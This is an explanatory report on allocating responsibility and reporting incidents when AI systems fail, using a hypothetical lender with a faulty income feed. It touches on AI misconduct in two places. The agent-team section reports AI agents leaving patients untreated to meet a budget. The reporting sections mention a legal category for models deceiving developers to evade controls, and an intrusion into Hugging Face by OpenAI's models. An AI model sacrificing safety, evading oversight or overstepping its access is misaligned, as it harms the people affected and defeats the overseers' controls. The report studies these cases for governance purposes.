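One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct reading of the water level, so the operators inferred it from a tank that stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they were working from wrong information, and managers had kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with the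 clogged pipe that started the accident.

Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge Uber. US accident investigators criticised Uber's supervision of its drivers but also found that this driver had been looking at her phone. A person in a moral crumple zone may therefore be partly at fault. Elish's cases show how blame can shift towards an operator, but they don't establish how often this happens.

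The lender's loan officers could end up in the same position. If their screen shows a score but not that the income was missing, they can't notice the false zero when they confirm a refusal. Requiring their signature would record who approved the decision without adding a check. Before the lender makes reviewers answerable, it should confirm that they can see the inputs, have time to read them and may overrule the score.

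### Providers and deployers under the AI Act

The AI Act assigns some duties to the provider and others to the deployer. For the lender's model, these duties begin in December 2027 with the rest of the high-risk rules. activeMind.legal's *Article 16* reproduces the list for providers. As the provider, the vendor must ensure the system meets the Act's requirements, put its own name and contact details on the system, run a quality management system, keep the documentation and put the system through its conformity assessment. It must also correct a system that breaks the rules.

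AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26* lists the deployer's duties. The lender must follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system, and stop using it if it may present a risk. It must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which offers some protection against a moral crumple zone. Financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to them under EU financial law.

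Article 26 also makes deployers responsible for input data to the extent that they control it. The lender has this duty because it chose the payroll-data supplier and loads the supplier's files. But the article requires only that the data be relevant and sufficiently representative, and does not mention accuracy. A regulator could argue that a false zero is not relevant data about anyone's income, but the wording is open to dispute.

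A deployer can also become a provider. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens to any company that does one of the following:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system, although a contract may allocate the obligations differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

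The original provider then stops being the provider of that system, but it must help its successor. The 2026 amendment specifies that this help includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignores this condition would take on all of a provider's duties without a right to the documents it needs to fulfil them.

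Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with whoever supplies its components or services, covering the information and access the provider needs. This requirement could be read to cover the lender's payroll feed, but the agreement would then have to be between the vendor and the payroll-data supplier, who may never have dealt with each other, rather than between the supplier and the lender.

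### One model from maker to user

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) works through several such cases. Two of them can be joined into a chain in which one company makes a general-purpose language model, an integrator builds a recruiting tool on it, and a retailer uses the tool.

| Event | Position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| The maker releases the model | The maker has the Act's separate duties for general-purpose models |
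| The integrator uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants | The integrator becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it has not altered the model |
| The retailer ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, as instructed | The retailer is a deployer |
| The retailer adds staff attendance records and video analysis, and uses the tool for promotions | The retailer probably becomes the provider |
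| The retailer only lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using the tool's own settings | Unclear |
| The integrator replaces the model with a newer version | The integrator remains the provider, but may need a new conformity assessment |

The unclear cases depend on the definition of a substantial modification, which is a change that the initial conformity assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's purpose. For example, lowering a cut-off changes who gets an interview even though the code stays the same. Schnurr points out that providers have a strategic choice, because the definition depends on what the initial assessment covered. If an integrator has a wide range of settings assessed at the start, its customers are free to adjust them. Having only a narrow range assessed passes the risk of a reassessment on to the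 customers.

If the integrator retrains the model, it may also become the provider of a new general-purpose model. The Act does not address this, but the Commission's guidelines supply a test, which Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses. The integrator becomes the new model's provider if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original model. Most companies that adapt a large model use far less.

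It is even less clear when occasional use becomes a high-risk purpose. Schnurr describes a company that licenses a general assistant for all its staff, some of whom use it to summarise and compare CVs. He warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that includes his paper, though the views are his own. His concern is still reasonable, because a company that only licenses an assistant could hardly document how the model works.

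A system can become less safe even if nobody has made a substantial modification. In another of Schnurr's cases, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second, from a different vendor, to monitor patients afterwards. The second system's alarm thresholds depend on the first system's risk scores. The first vendor then recalibrates its model in an update that was planned for in its conformity assessment. The scores now mean something slightly different, so the second system may miss patients whose condition is getting worse. Both vendors have followed the rules, and only the hospital is in a position to see the two systems together.

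### Three lines and a responsibility chart

Companies usually divide this work according to the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors last revised in 2020. The first line runs the system and manages its risks. At the lender, this line consists of the data team, the loan officers and the model owner, the manager in charge of how the lender uses the credit model. The second line is a risk function that sets rules and challenges the operating teams' work. The third is internal audit, which reports to the board and tests whether everyone else does their job.

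The risk function and the auditors add protection to the data team's checks only if they look at different evidence. If each of the three had an independent 80% chance of catching a fault, all three would miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2³). But if the risk function and the auditors read the data team's report instead of the data, they will miss whatever the report misses, and all three will miss the fault close to 20% of the time.

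A responsibility chart divides the work into tasks and shows who has which role in each. The common RACI version marks who is responsible for a task (does it), accountable (answers for it), consulted (gives advice beforehand) and informed (hears about it afterwards). Each task should have exactly one accountable person, who usually also approves the work. The chart usually doesn't show who pays for losses, which is a matter for contracts and insurance.

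### US bank guidance since April 2026

For US banks, the main text on these roles was SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk. It called for validation by people who had neither developed nor used the model. The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) attributes the change to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling, and emphasises an approach tailored to each bank's size and risks.

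The guidance now has a narrower scope. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied it, defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, which excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models. Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, a consultancy's summary, adds that the agencies now allow more flexibility over who validates a model but expect closer oversight of vendors' models.

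The bulletin says that generative and agentic AI models "are not within the scope of this guidance" because they are new and changing quickly. A footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* leaves each bank to decide on controls for the excluded tools under its own risk management.

The OCC has since partly filled this gap for the banks it supervises. Its bulletin of 4 November, *Super Intelligence* (2026), introduced a framework for bank examiners and takes its title from the US government's new term for artificial intelligence. The April principles apply to non-generative models, so the framework is mainly for generative and agentic ones (OCC, 2026). It suggests that controls should depend on the consequences of a failure rather than the sophistication of the technology. A simple agent that can initiate payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.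 Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that examiners may look for accountable executives, an owner for each use and approval at lifecycle gates, but that the framework creates no requirements for banks.

If the lender were a large US bank, the April guidance would cover its credit model but not the assistant that summarises applicants' letters. The software that reads the payroll file follows fixed rules, so it probably would not count as a model, but a careful validator would still test the data it produces.

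### The gap in the income feed

Three parties handle the lender's income data feed, and the risk register listed the head of credit data as the owner of the risk that the data is unreliable. Suppose the committee filed that entry but nobody changed their daily work, so the monthly comparison with payslips never began.

| Party | What it checks | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll-data supplier | The file is complete and in the agreed format, which permits zeros | The lender will query incomes that look wrong |
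| Lender's data team | The file arrives and loads without errors | The supplier has verified the incomes, and the model owner would notice odd scores |
| Model owner | The scores and the overall approval rate look normal | The data team has approved the inputs |

All three can show that they did their jobs, yet nobody compares a recorded income with a real one. An ordinary responsibility chart might not show this gap, because it would probably have one row for "income data", assigned to the data team. The gap is visible only if the chart has a row for each check.

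Adding more people can make such a gap more likely. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed the problem in *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985). Suppose that any of n parties can run a check at cost c, that one check is enough, and that each party loses a if nobody checks. If every party skips the check with probability q, a party that skips it expects to lose a·qⁿ⁻¹. In equilibrium this equals c, so

q = (c/a)^(1/(n−1)), and the chance that nobody checks is qⁿ = (c/a)^(n/(n−1)).

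If a missed fault costs each party ten times as much as a check, a party on its own will always check. With three parties, each skips the check 32% of the time, and nobody checks in about 3% of cases. With nine, each skips it 75% of the time, and nobody checks in 7.5% of cases. The lender's case is probably worse, because the supplier loses little when the lender refuses a good applicant.

The remedy is to assign each check to someone specific. In the chart below, R marks who does the task, A who answers for it, C who gives advice and I who is informed.

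| Task | Supplier | Data team | Head of credit data | Model owner | Risk function |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark missing incomes as missing, never as zero | R | C | A | I | – |
| Count zero incomes every day | – | R | A | I | – |
| Compare incomes with payslips every month, by group | – | R | A | I | C |
| Test any new file format before using it | C | R | A | C | I |
| Send refusals to a human reviewer after an alert | – | I | C | R, A | I |
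| Confirm every quarter that the checks took place | – | C | C | I | R, A |

The supplier is bound by its row of the chart only if the lender writes those duties into the contract, along with a duty to give notice of format changes. The head of credit data answers for four tasks and needs the budget and authority to get them done. Without those, the chart would only move the moral crumple zone to a more senior person, who would be blamed for failures they had little power to prevent.

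### Diffusion of responsibility among AI agents

Something similar can happen when the workers are AI agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of the same model, each made up of a project manager and eight coders. One task was to build a program that decides which of 100 intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents were told to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 or less.

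An average of $1,000 pays for treating 14 patients, and 28 had sepsis, so any program that met the budget would leave at least half of them untreated. The researchers wanted to see whether the agents would exceed the budget or leave patients with sepsis untreated.

Teams of agents sacrificed safety more often than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the team's sepsis detection rate was about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, five for another and one for the last. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent or from tests on a different task.

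In the sepsis task, a single agent's safety score was 24 points higher than a team's across the five models. The main reason seems to have been diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because others could act. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it would harm patients, and to try to fix it once they knew. Accounting for differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs reduced the gap to 4 points.

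They then tried different ways of assigning responsibility. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably close the gap, and neither did peer review or a group chat. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the team's safety score by 26 points on average, though the results were uneven for two of the models. Adding a written safety specification from the project manager raised the gain to 32 points, and this combination was the most reliable. The specification alone added 15 points, apparently by making the agents more cautious, since they did not test more often.

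These results call for caution because Srinivasan and colleagues tested only five Claude models and used one of them, Sonnet 4.6, to classify the agents' behaviour. Diffusion of responsibility also explained much less of the gap in the news task. Staying within an assigned task is often the right behaviour for an agent, and a safety lead that can edit every file could do more damage if an attacker took control of it. Still, naming a lead worked better than telling everyone to be responsible, which matches the advice to have one accountable person for each task.

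### Who pays for the harm

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled in February 2024 that the airline was liable for wrong information from a chatbot on its website. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused the refund. It argued that it was not liable for information the chatbot gave, and that the correct policy was elsewhere on its site. The tribunal rejected both arguments because the chatbot was part of the website and Moffatt had no reason to trust one page over another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

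The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the sum was small, but the reasoning extends easily to the lender, which could not avoid responsibility for a refusal by blaming its model. Developers can't always shift responsibility to their customers either. In a 2023 case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a bureau itself makes an automated decision under data protection law when it calculates a score on which a lender relies heavily.

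For physical harm, the EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Courts may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. Manufacturers can be liable for defects that arise from later updates under their control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control takes on a manufacturer's liability. If several companies are liable, the injured person can recover the full amount from any of them.

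The directive would not help the lender's refused applicants, because it covers death, injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data files, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. The applicants would have to rely on anti-discrimination, data protection or consumer credit law. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some fault-based claims easier to prove, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

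Insurance may not cover the difference. An opinion piece in American Banker cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT, which found that US lawsuits over generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025, and that standard policies leave significant gaps. The growth started from a very small base, but a lender should still check whether its policy covers a wrong automated decision before relying on it.

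### Strict responsibility or responsibility by control

Making developers strictly responsible for whatever their systems do would simplify all this. Developers know the model best, they can reach every customer with a single repair, and an injured person would know whom to sue. Strict responsibility would also take some of the blame off operators. But the vendor never sees the lender's payroll feed, so it could not have checked it, and a lender that bore none of the losses would have less reason to check. Developers might also forbid high-risk uses, which Article 25 already gives them a reason to do.

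The alternative is to hold each party responsible for what it could have prevented. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Splitting the cost equally can discourage prevention. Suppose a lender could run a monthly payslip check that costs €3,000 and prevents €6,000 in expected losses. If the lender and two other companies share losses equally, the check saves each of them only €2,000, so none of them will pay for it alone. The lender will pay for it if it bears the whole loss, because the check then saves it €6,000.

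Assigning responsibility to whoever controls a risk is the better way to prevent failures, but it is hard on the person harmed, who can't see who controlled what. The lender should therefore answer to the applicant and then recover its costs from the supplier or vendor if the fault was theirs. This works badly when a small lender has to accept a large vendor's standard contract that makes the vendor liable for nothing. The AI Office may publish model contract terms under Article 25, but these would be voluntary and would cover providers' contracts with their own suppliers, not the lender's contract with its vendor.

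## From an alert to a reported incident

Contracts and responsibility charts specify who must act when a check fails, but not what that person should do first. An alert shows only that something may be wrong, and there are seven steps between an alert and an investigation.

1. Confirm it. An analyst opens individual cases to rule out chance, a seasonal change or a fault in the monitoring software. If half of the zero incomes in the lender's files were false, ten randomly chosen payslips would reveal at least one of them 99.9% of the time, so this step need take no more than an afternoon.
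2. Rate its severity. The rating depends on how serious the harm is, how many people it affects, whether anyone can undo it and whether it is continuing. The lender's fault adds about eight refusals a day. While the facts are unclear, staff should assume the worst plausible explanation, because they can lower the rating later.
3. Name an incident lead. This person coordinates the response and can suspend the system. The head of credit data would be a poor choice, since the lead may have to criticise how the lender checked its own income data. Someone from the risk function would be better.
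4. Contain the harm. The lender could send refusals to a human reviewer, block scores based on a zero income or stop using the model.
5. Preserve the evidence. Containment often changes the system, so the team should first copy whatever it can copy in a few minutes.
6. Notify. The vendor and the payroll-data supplier need to know at once, the authorities within any legal time limit, and the refused applicants as soon as the lender can say who they are.
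7. Decide how deep to investigate. Some incidents need a one-page record and others need months of work.

### What to keep, and why it disappears

An investigator has to reconstruct what the system did on a particular day, but ordinary business routines destroy much of the evidence, usually without any intent to hide it.

| Evidence | How it disappears |
|---|---|
| Model version and parameters | The vendor installs a new version over the old one, or retires a hosted model |
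| Prompts and standing instructions | Someone edits them in a live settings page that keeps no history |
| Inputs as they arrived | The supplier sends a corrected file that overwrites the faulty one, or the lender deletes raw files after loading them |
| Outputs | The database keeps the final decision but not the score, or a recalculation replaces the score |
| Tool logs | The logging software deletes old entries to save space |
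| Configuration, such as cut-offs and software versions | The system stores only its current settings |
| Approvals, alerts and staff messages | The chat service deletes old messages, or the person who approved the model leaves |

A language model can produce a different answer to the same prompt the next time, because most services choose each word partly at random and the supplier may have changed the model since. A saved copy of the original answer is therefore the only reliable evidence of what the user saw.

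The incident lead should therefore suspend automatic deletion on the first day and ask the vendor and the supplier in writing to do the same. Data protection law limits how long the lender may keep applicants' payslips, but makes an exception for data an organisation needs for legal claims. Latham & Watkins (2025) advises companies to prepare their reporting procedures in advance and preserve evidence.

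### When Article 73 requires a report

Under the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to their health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

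DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which has drawn broad criticism from industry.

According to Article 73 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the provider must report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. If someone has died, the limit is 10 days, and a suspected link is enough. The limit is two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which is a breach of EU law that harms people across several member states. To meet these limits, the provider may send an incomplete first report and complete it later.

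The report goes to the market surveillance authority of the country where the incident occurred. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days and immediately notify the Commission. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the public bodies that protect them. Under the Council of the European Union's text of the 2026 amendment, some reports go to the Commission's AI Office instead, mainly when the same company has developed both a general-purpose model and the system built on it.

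Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authority and any importer or distributor. If the deployer can't reach the provider, it takes on the reporting duty itself. Latham & Watkins puts the maximum fine for breaches at €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher.

### Repairing a system that is also evidence

After reporting the incident, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authority before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

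Preserving evidence can conflict with an urgent repair. Suppose the vendor could retrain the lender's model overnight so that it gives no score when income is zero. That would protect the next day's applicants, but if the new version replaced the only copy of the old one, nobody could later test how the old model had treated false zeros. Waiting two weeks to preserve the evidence would lead to more than 100 extra refusals.

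The bar, read literally, covers investigations but not repairs. A provider would be unwise to rely on that wording, because a regulator could argue that a repair that destroys evidence does the same damage. The provider can usually avoid the conflict by copying the system, sending an incomplete report and then making the repair, all on the same day, because Article 73 requires it to inform the authority but not to wait for permission. Engineers can keep an exact copy of software while they repair the one in use, which they can't do with a crashed aircraft. Copying is harder if the system keeps learning from new data or depends on another company's hosted model.

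The prohibition applies only to the provider, so the lender could correct its income feed and overwrite the faulty files without breaking it. The vendor's contract should therefore require the lender to keep those files.

### Guidance that is still a draft

Article 73 required the European Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft and a reporting form on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. The Future of Privacy Forum reported in summer 2026 that the final version was still unpublished, and it doesn't appear to have come out by early December. The draft is therefore the best indication of the Commission's thinking, but providers can't treat it as settled.

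The draft guidance's rule on fundamental rights matters most to the lender. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* (2025), the draft treats a breach as reportable only if it interferes significantly with those rights on a large scale. The draft gives discriminatory credit scoring as an example.

Tech Policy Press' *EU regulations are not ready for multiagent AI incidents* criticises the draft for assuming that one system fails once, for one simple reason. The article is mainly about interacting AI systems, but the lender's case also fits this assumption badly, because the harm built up over many small decisions and three organisations handled the data behind them.

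### The lender's eleven weeks

Suppose that the vendor first sold the model in January 2028, so the high-risk rules apply to it, and that the supplier changed its file on 1 March.

| Date in 2028 | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The supplier starts sending missing incomes as zero, and the file loads without errors |
| 3 April | The monthly report shows an overall PSI of 0.10; an analyst puts it down to the season |
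| 2 May | The next report shows the same value, and nobody acts |
| 15 May | A refused applicant complains and attaches payslips |
| 16 May | An analyst opens ten files with a zero income, finds wages on nine of the payslips, and compares approval rates by group |
| 17 May | The incident lead copies the files, sends refusals to a human reviewer and informs the vendor and the authority |
| 31 May | The vendor's report is due, if the 15 days run from 16 May |

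By 16 May the fault had caused about 600 extra refusals, half of them in group B. The analyst confirmed the problem in one day, so nearly all of the eleven weeks passed before anyone looked at an individual file.

The deadline depends on when somebody became "aware", which Article 73 does not define. A sensible approach would count from when a reasonably careful company would have confirmed the problem. Counting from the alert on 3 April seems too harsh, since an alert is not yet an incident. The report would have been due on 18 April, four weeks before anyone knew what had happened. But counting only from a confirmed finding would let a company postpone the deadline by not investigating. It's also unclear whether the lender's awareness sets the vendor's deadline, because the text refers to the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer". Given this uncertainty, the vendor should plan for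 the earlier date.

Whether the refusals are reportable depends first on whether they broke EU law on fundamental rights. If the groups differed in ethnic origin, the refusals probably did. The Race Equality Directive of 2000 covers services available to the public, including loans, and prohibits neutral practices that put one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage without good justification, which a lender could hardly provide for a false zero. If the groups differed in age, the case for a breach would be weaker, because the EU's directive on age discrimination covers employment, not lending.

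Article 73 requires a link between the AI system and the incident, not a defect in the vendor's code. The refusals followed from the model's scores, so that link exists even if the model worked correctly and the data were wrong, as the vendor might also argue. The vendor has a better argument about scale, since the draft sets no number for "large". Still, the vendor should report this case, because there were about 300 extra refusals in one ethnic group and the draft uses this type of system as an example. The vendor also has little to lose by filing an incomplete report, but could be fined for filing late.

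### Four reporting clocks

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that in July 2025 only China and the EU required companies to report incidents involving general-purpose AI. US states have since added their own rules.

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. Their providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Commission's Code of Practice, which companies may choose to sign, sets deadlines in days for these reports. It also calls for an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

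| Rules | Who reports, and to whom | Time limit | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, usually to a national authority | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for other cases | Binding in practice from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models, to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other cases | Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026 |
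| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In effect since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from a finding or reasonable belief; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, for imminent danger | In effect from 1 January 2027 |

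Both state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so neither would cover the lender's credit model. Davis Polk (2026) reports that the final New York law was signed on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by nine tenths, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

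The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline, which is 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition of a "critical safety incident". Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

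They apply this definition to the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July 2026. They conclude that the state laws arguably didn't require a report, because nobody was injured, the models may not have deceived OpenAI, and it is debatable whether the intrusion raised catastrophic risk. Under this definition, a company has to know how dangerous an event was before reporting it, although one purpose of a report is to help others find that out.

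OpenAI also told the EU's AI Office about the intrusion. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that EU law required the intrusion to be reported, but that future incidents may fall outside the requirement. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards.

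### A common form

If every authority designs its own form, it is hard to combine the reports and find patterns. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) proposes a shared set of 29 items, most of them optional. They cover basic facts about the event, the harm and who suffered it, the economic setting, the data, the model, and the task the system was performing. A country can add its own questions and still compare its answers with those of other countries. The framework creates no duty to report and sets no deadline.

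The Commission intends its own reporting rules to align with the framework. The California Legislature requires a much shorter form, which must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Such a form is quick to complete during an emergency, but it could miss important details. In the lender's case, "The model refused too many people in March" would be true, but an authority could not tell from it that the income data had failed, or that other lenders might be using the same supplier.

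### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet while she was trapped underneath.

Cruise met several government agencies the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff played the video to officials without mentioning the dragging, and a poor internet connection probably prevented some officials from seeing it. Cruise's statements to the press and its written report to the federal road safety regulator also omitted the dragging.

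California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Two days later Cruise halted driverless operations nationwide. In November it recalled 950 cars to change their software, and its chief executive resigned. Cruise later paid $112,500 to a state regulator and $1.5 million to a federal one. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to a $500,000 criminal fine. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business the following month.

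Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to officials, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to mislead regulators. The later admission makes the conduct look worse, but in both accounts Cruise left out something its staff knew. Article 73's allowance for incomplete first reports is meant for facts that a provider has not yet established. The lender's vendor could properly write that it did not yet know the number of refusals, but it could not properly omit the difference between the groups on the grounds that the figures looked bad.

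### Candour and confidentiality

Critics of reporting duties argue that companies say less when a regulator can use their words against them. The draft EU guidance gives some support to this worry because its purposes, as listed in Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), include both early warning and holding providers accountable. Early warning depends on companies volunteering bad news, and punishing them for what they report gives them a reason to withhold it.

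A simple calculation shows how strong that reason can be. Let d be the cost a company expects from disclosing an incident, such as lawsuits and lost customers. Let F be the fine for concealment, and q the chance that a concealed incident comes out anyway. Reporting costs d, while concealment costs q(d + F) on average, so reporting is the cheaper choice only if

d < qF / (1 − q).

With California's maximum penalty of $1 million and a 20% chance of discovery, the right-hand side is $250,000. A developer that expects a larger loss from disclosure would save money by keeping quiet. The EU's maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €60 million for a company with €2 billion in turnover. With the same 20% chance of discovery, reporting is cheaper if disclosure would cost the company less than €15 million. Companies don't decide on money alone, and the fines were the smallest part of Cruise's losses. But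 the formula shows how three remedies would encourage reporting, since higher fines raise F, whistleblower protection raises q, and confidentiality lowers d.

California uses all three to some degree. Its law protects employees who report risks, whereas New York's does not, according to Morrison Foerster. Both states exempt incident reports from public disclosure and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. According to act legal, the European Commission has said that reporting an incident with a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing.

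A duty to report works only alongside a duty to monitor, because a company could otherwise avoid finding anything to report. Arnold and Llerena warn that a reporting duty tied to risk assessments, without minimum standards for those assessments, rewards companies that do fewer of them or do them badly.

Aviation offers a model for reporting events that caused no harm. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports of near misses and other hazards from pilots, controllers and mechanics. It removes their names, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

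Denmark went further in 2001 by requiring air traffic controllers to file such reports, while promising them confidentiality and freedom from punishment. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg reports in *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (2003) that the number of reports rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the first year after it. The increase is strong evidence that fear of punishment had kept people silent, and it shows that people can be candid even when reporting is compulsory, but it doesn't prove that flying became safer.

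AI regulators can't copy this exactly. Aviation has thousands of pilots, but so few companies build frontier models that a description of an incident may identify the developer even without a name. Confidentiality can also hurt the people affected, since the applicants the lender refused could not challenge a decision if they never learned that the data behind it were false. The best arrangement is probably to require named reports of serious incidents and let people report hazards confidentially and without penalty. If an analyst at another lender noticed false zeros before anyone was refused, a warning through the confidential channel could reach every customer of the same supplier.

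### How deep to investigate

A scheme that encourages reports will produce more of them than anyone can investigate fully. The harm an event caused is a poor basis for choosing which reports to investigate, because whether a fault hurts anybody often depends on luck. The team should also consider how much harm the fault could have caused, whether it understands the cause, and how many other systems share the faulty part.

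By these criteria, the printing error in the lender's risk ratings needs only a short record, because it leads to about 20 wrong refusals and its cause is obvious. The income fault needs a full investigation. It affected hundreds of people, and other lenders may use the same supplier. Nobody yet knows why the supplier changed its file, or why two monthly reports in a row led to no action.

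## Finding the root causes of an AI failure

By 17 May 2028 the lender knows that its income files contain false zeros, but not how they got there, whether they account for all the extra refusals, or why eleven weeks passed before anyone opened a file. Answering these questions means finding different kinds of causes.

- The immediate cause is the event or condition that directly produced the harm. Here, the model scored people with ordinary wages as though they earned nothing.
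- A contributing factor made the failure likelier, longer or worse. The analyst who put the April alert down to the season did not create the fault, but the decision let it run for another six weeks.
- A root cause lies further back, and a lasting repair has to remove it. If the lender has no way of making sure that planned checks actually start, its next data feed can fail in the same way.

Fixing only the immediate cause may not prevent similar failures. For example, the supplier could stop sending zeros in June, then start sending weekly pay labelled as monthly pay in July.

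### Five whys

The simplest method comes from Toyota. An investigator states the failure, asks why it happened, checks the answer against the evidence, and asks why again until reaching something the organisation can change. The production engineer Taiichi Ohno illustrated it with a machine that had stopped. Its fuse had blown because a bearing lacked oil, and the bearing lacked oil because metal scrap had worn the oil pump's shaft and weakened the pump. A new fuse would have restarted the machine for a while, but a filter on the pump solved the problem.

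For the lender, the questions might run as follows.

1. Why did the lender refuse people who would have repaid? The model gave them low scores.
2. Why were the scores low? The recorded incomes were zero.
3. Why were they zero? The supplier's new software writes a zero where the old version left a blank.
4. Why did the lender's software accept the zeros? Its rules allow them, because some applicants have no income.
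5. Why did nobody notice so many? Nobody was comparing recorded incomes with real ones.

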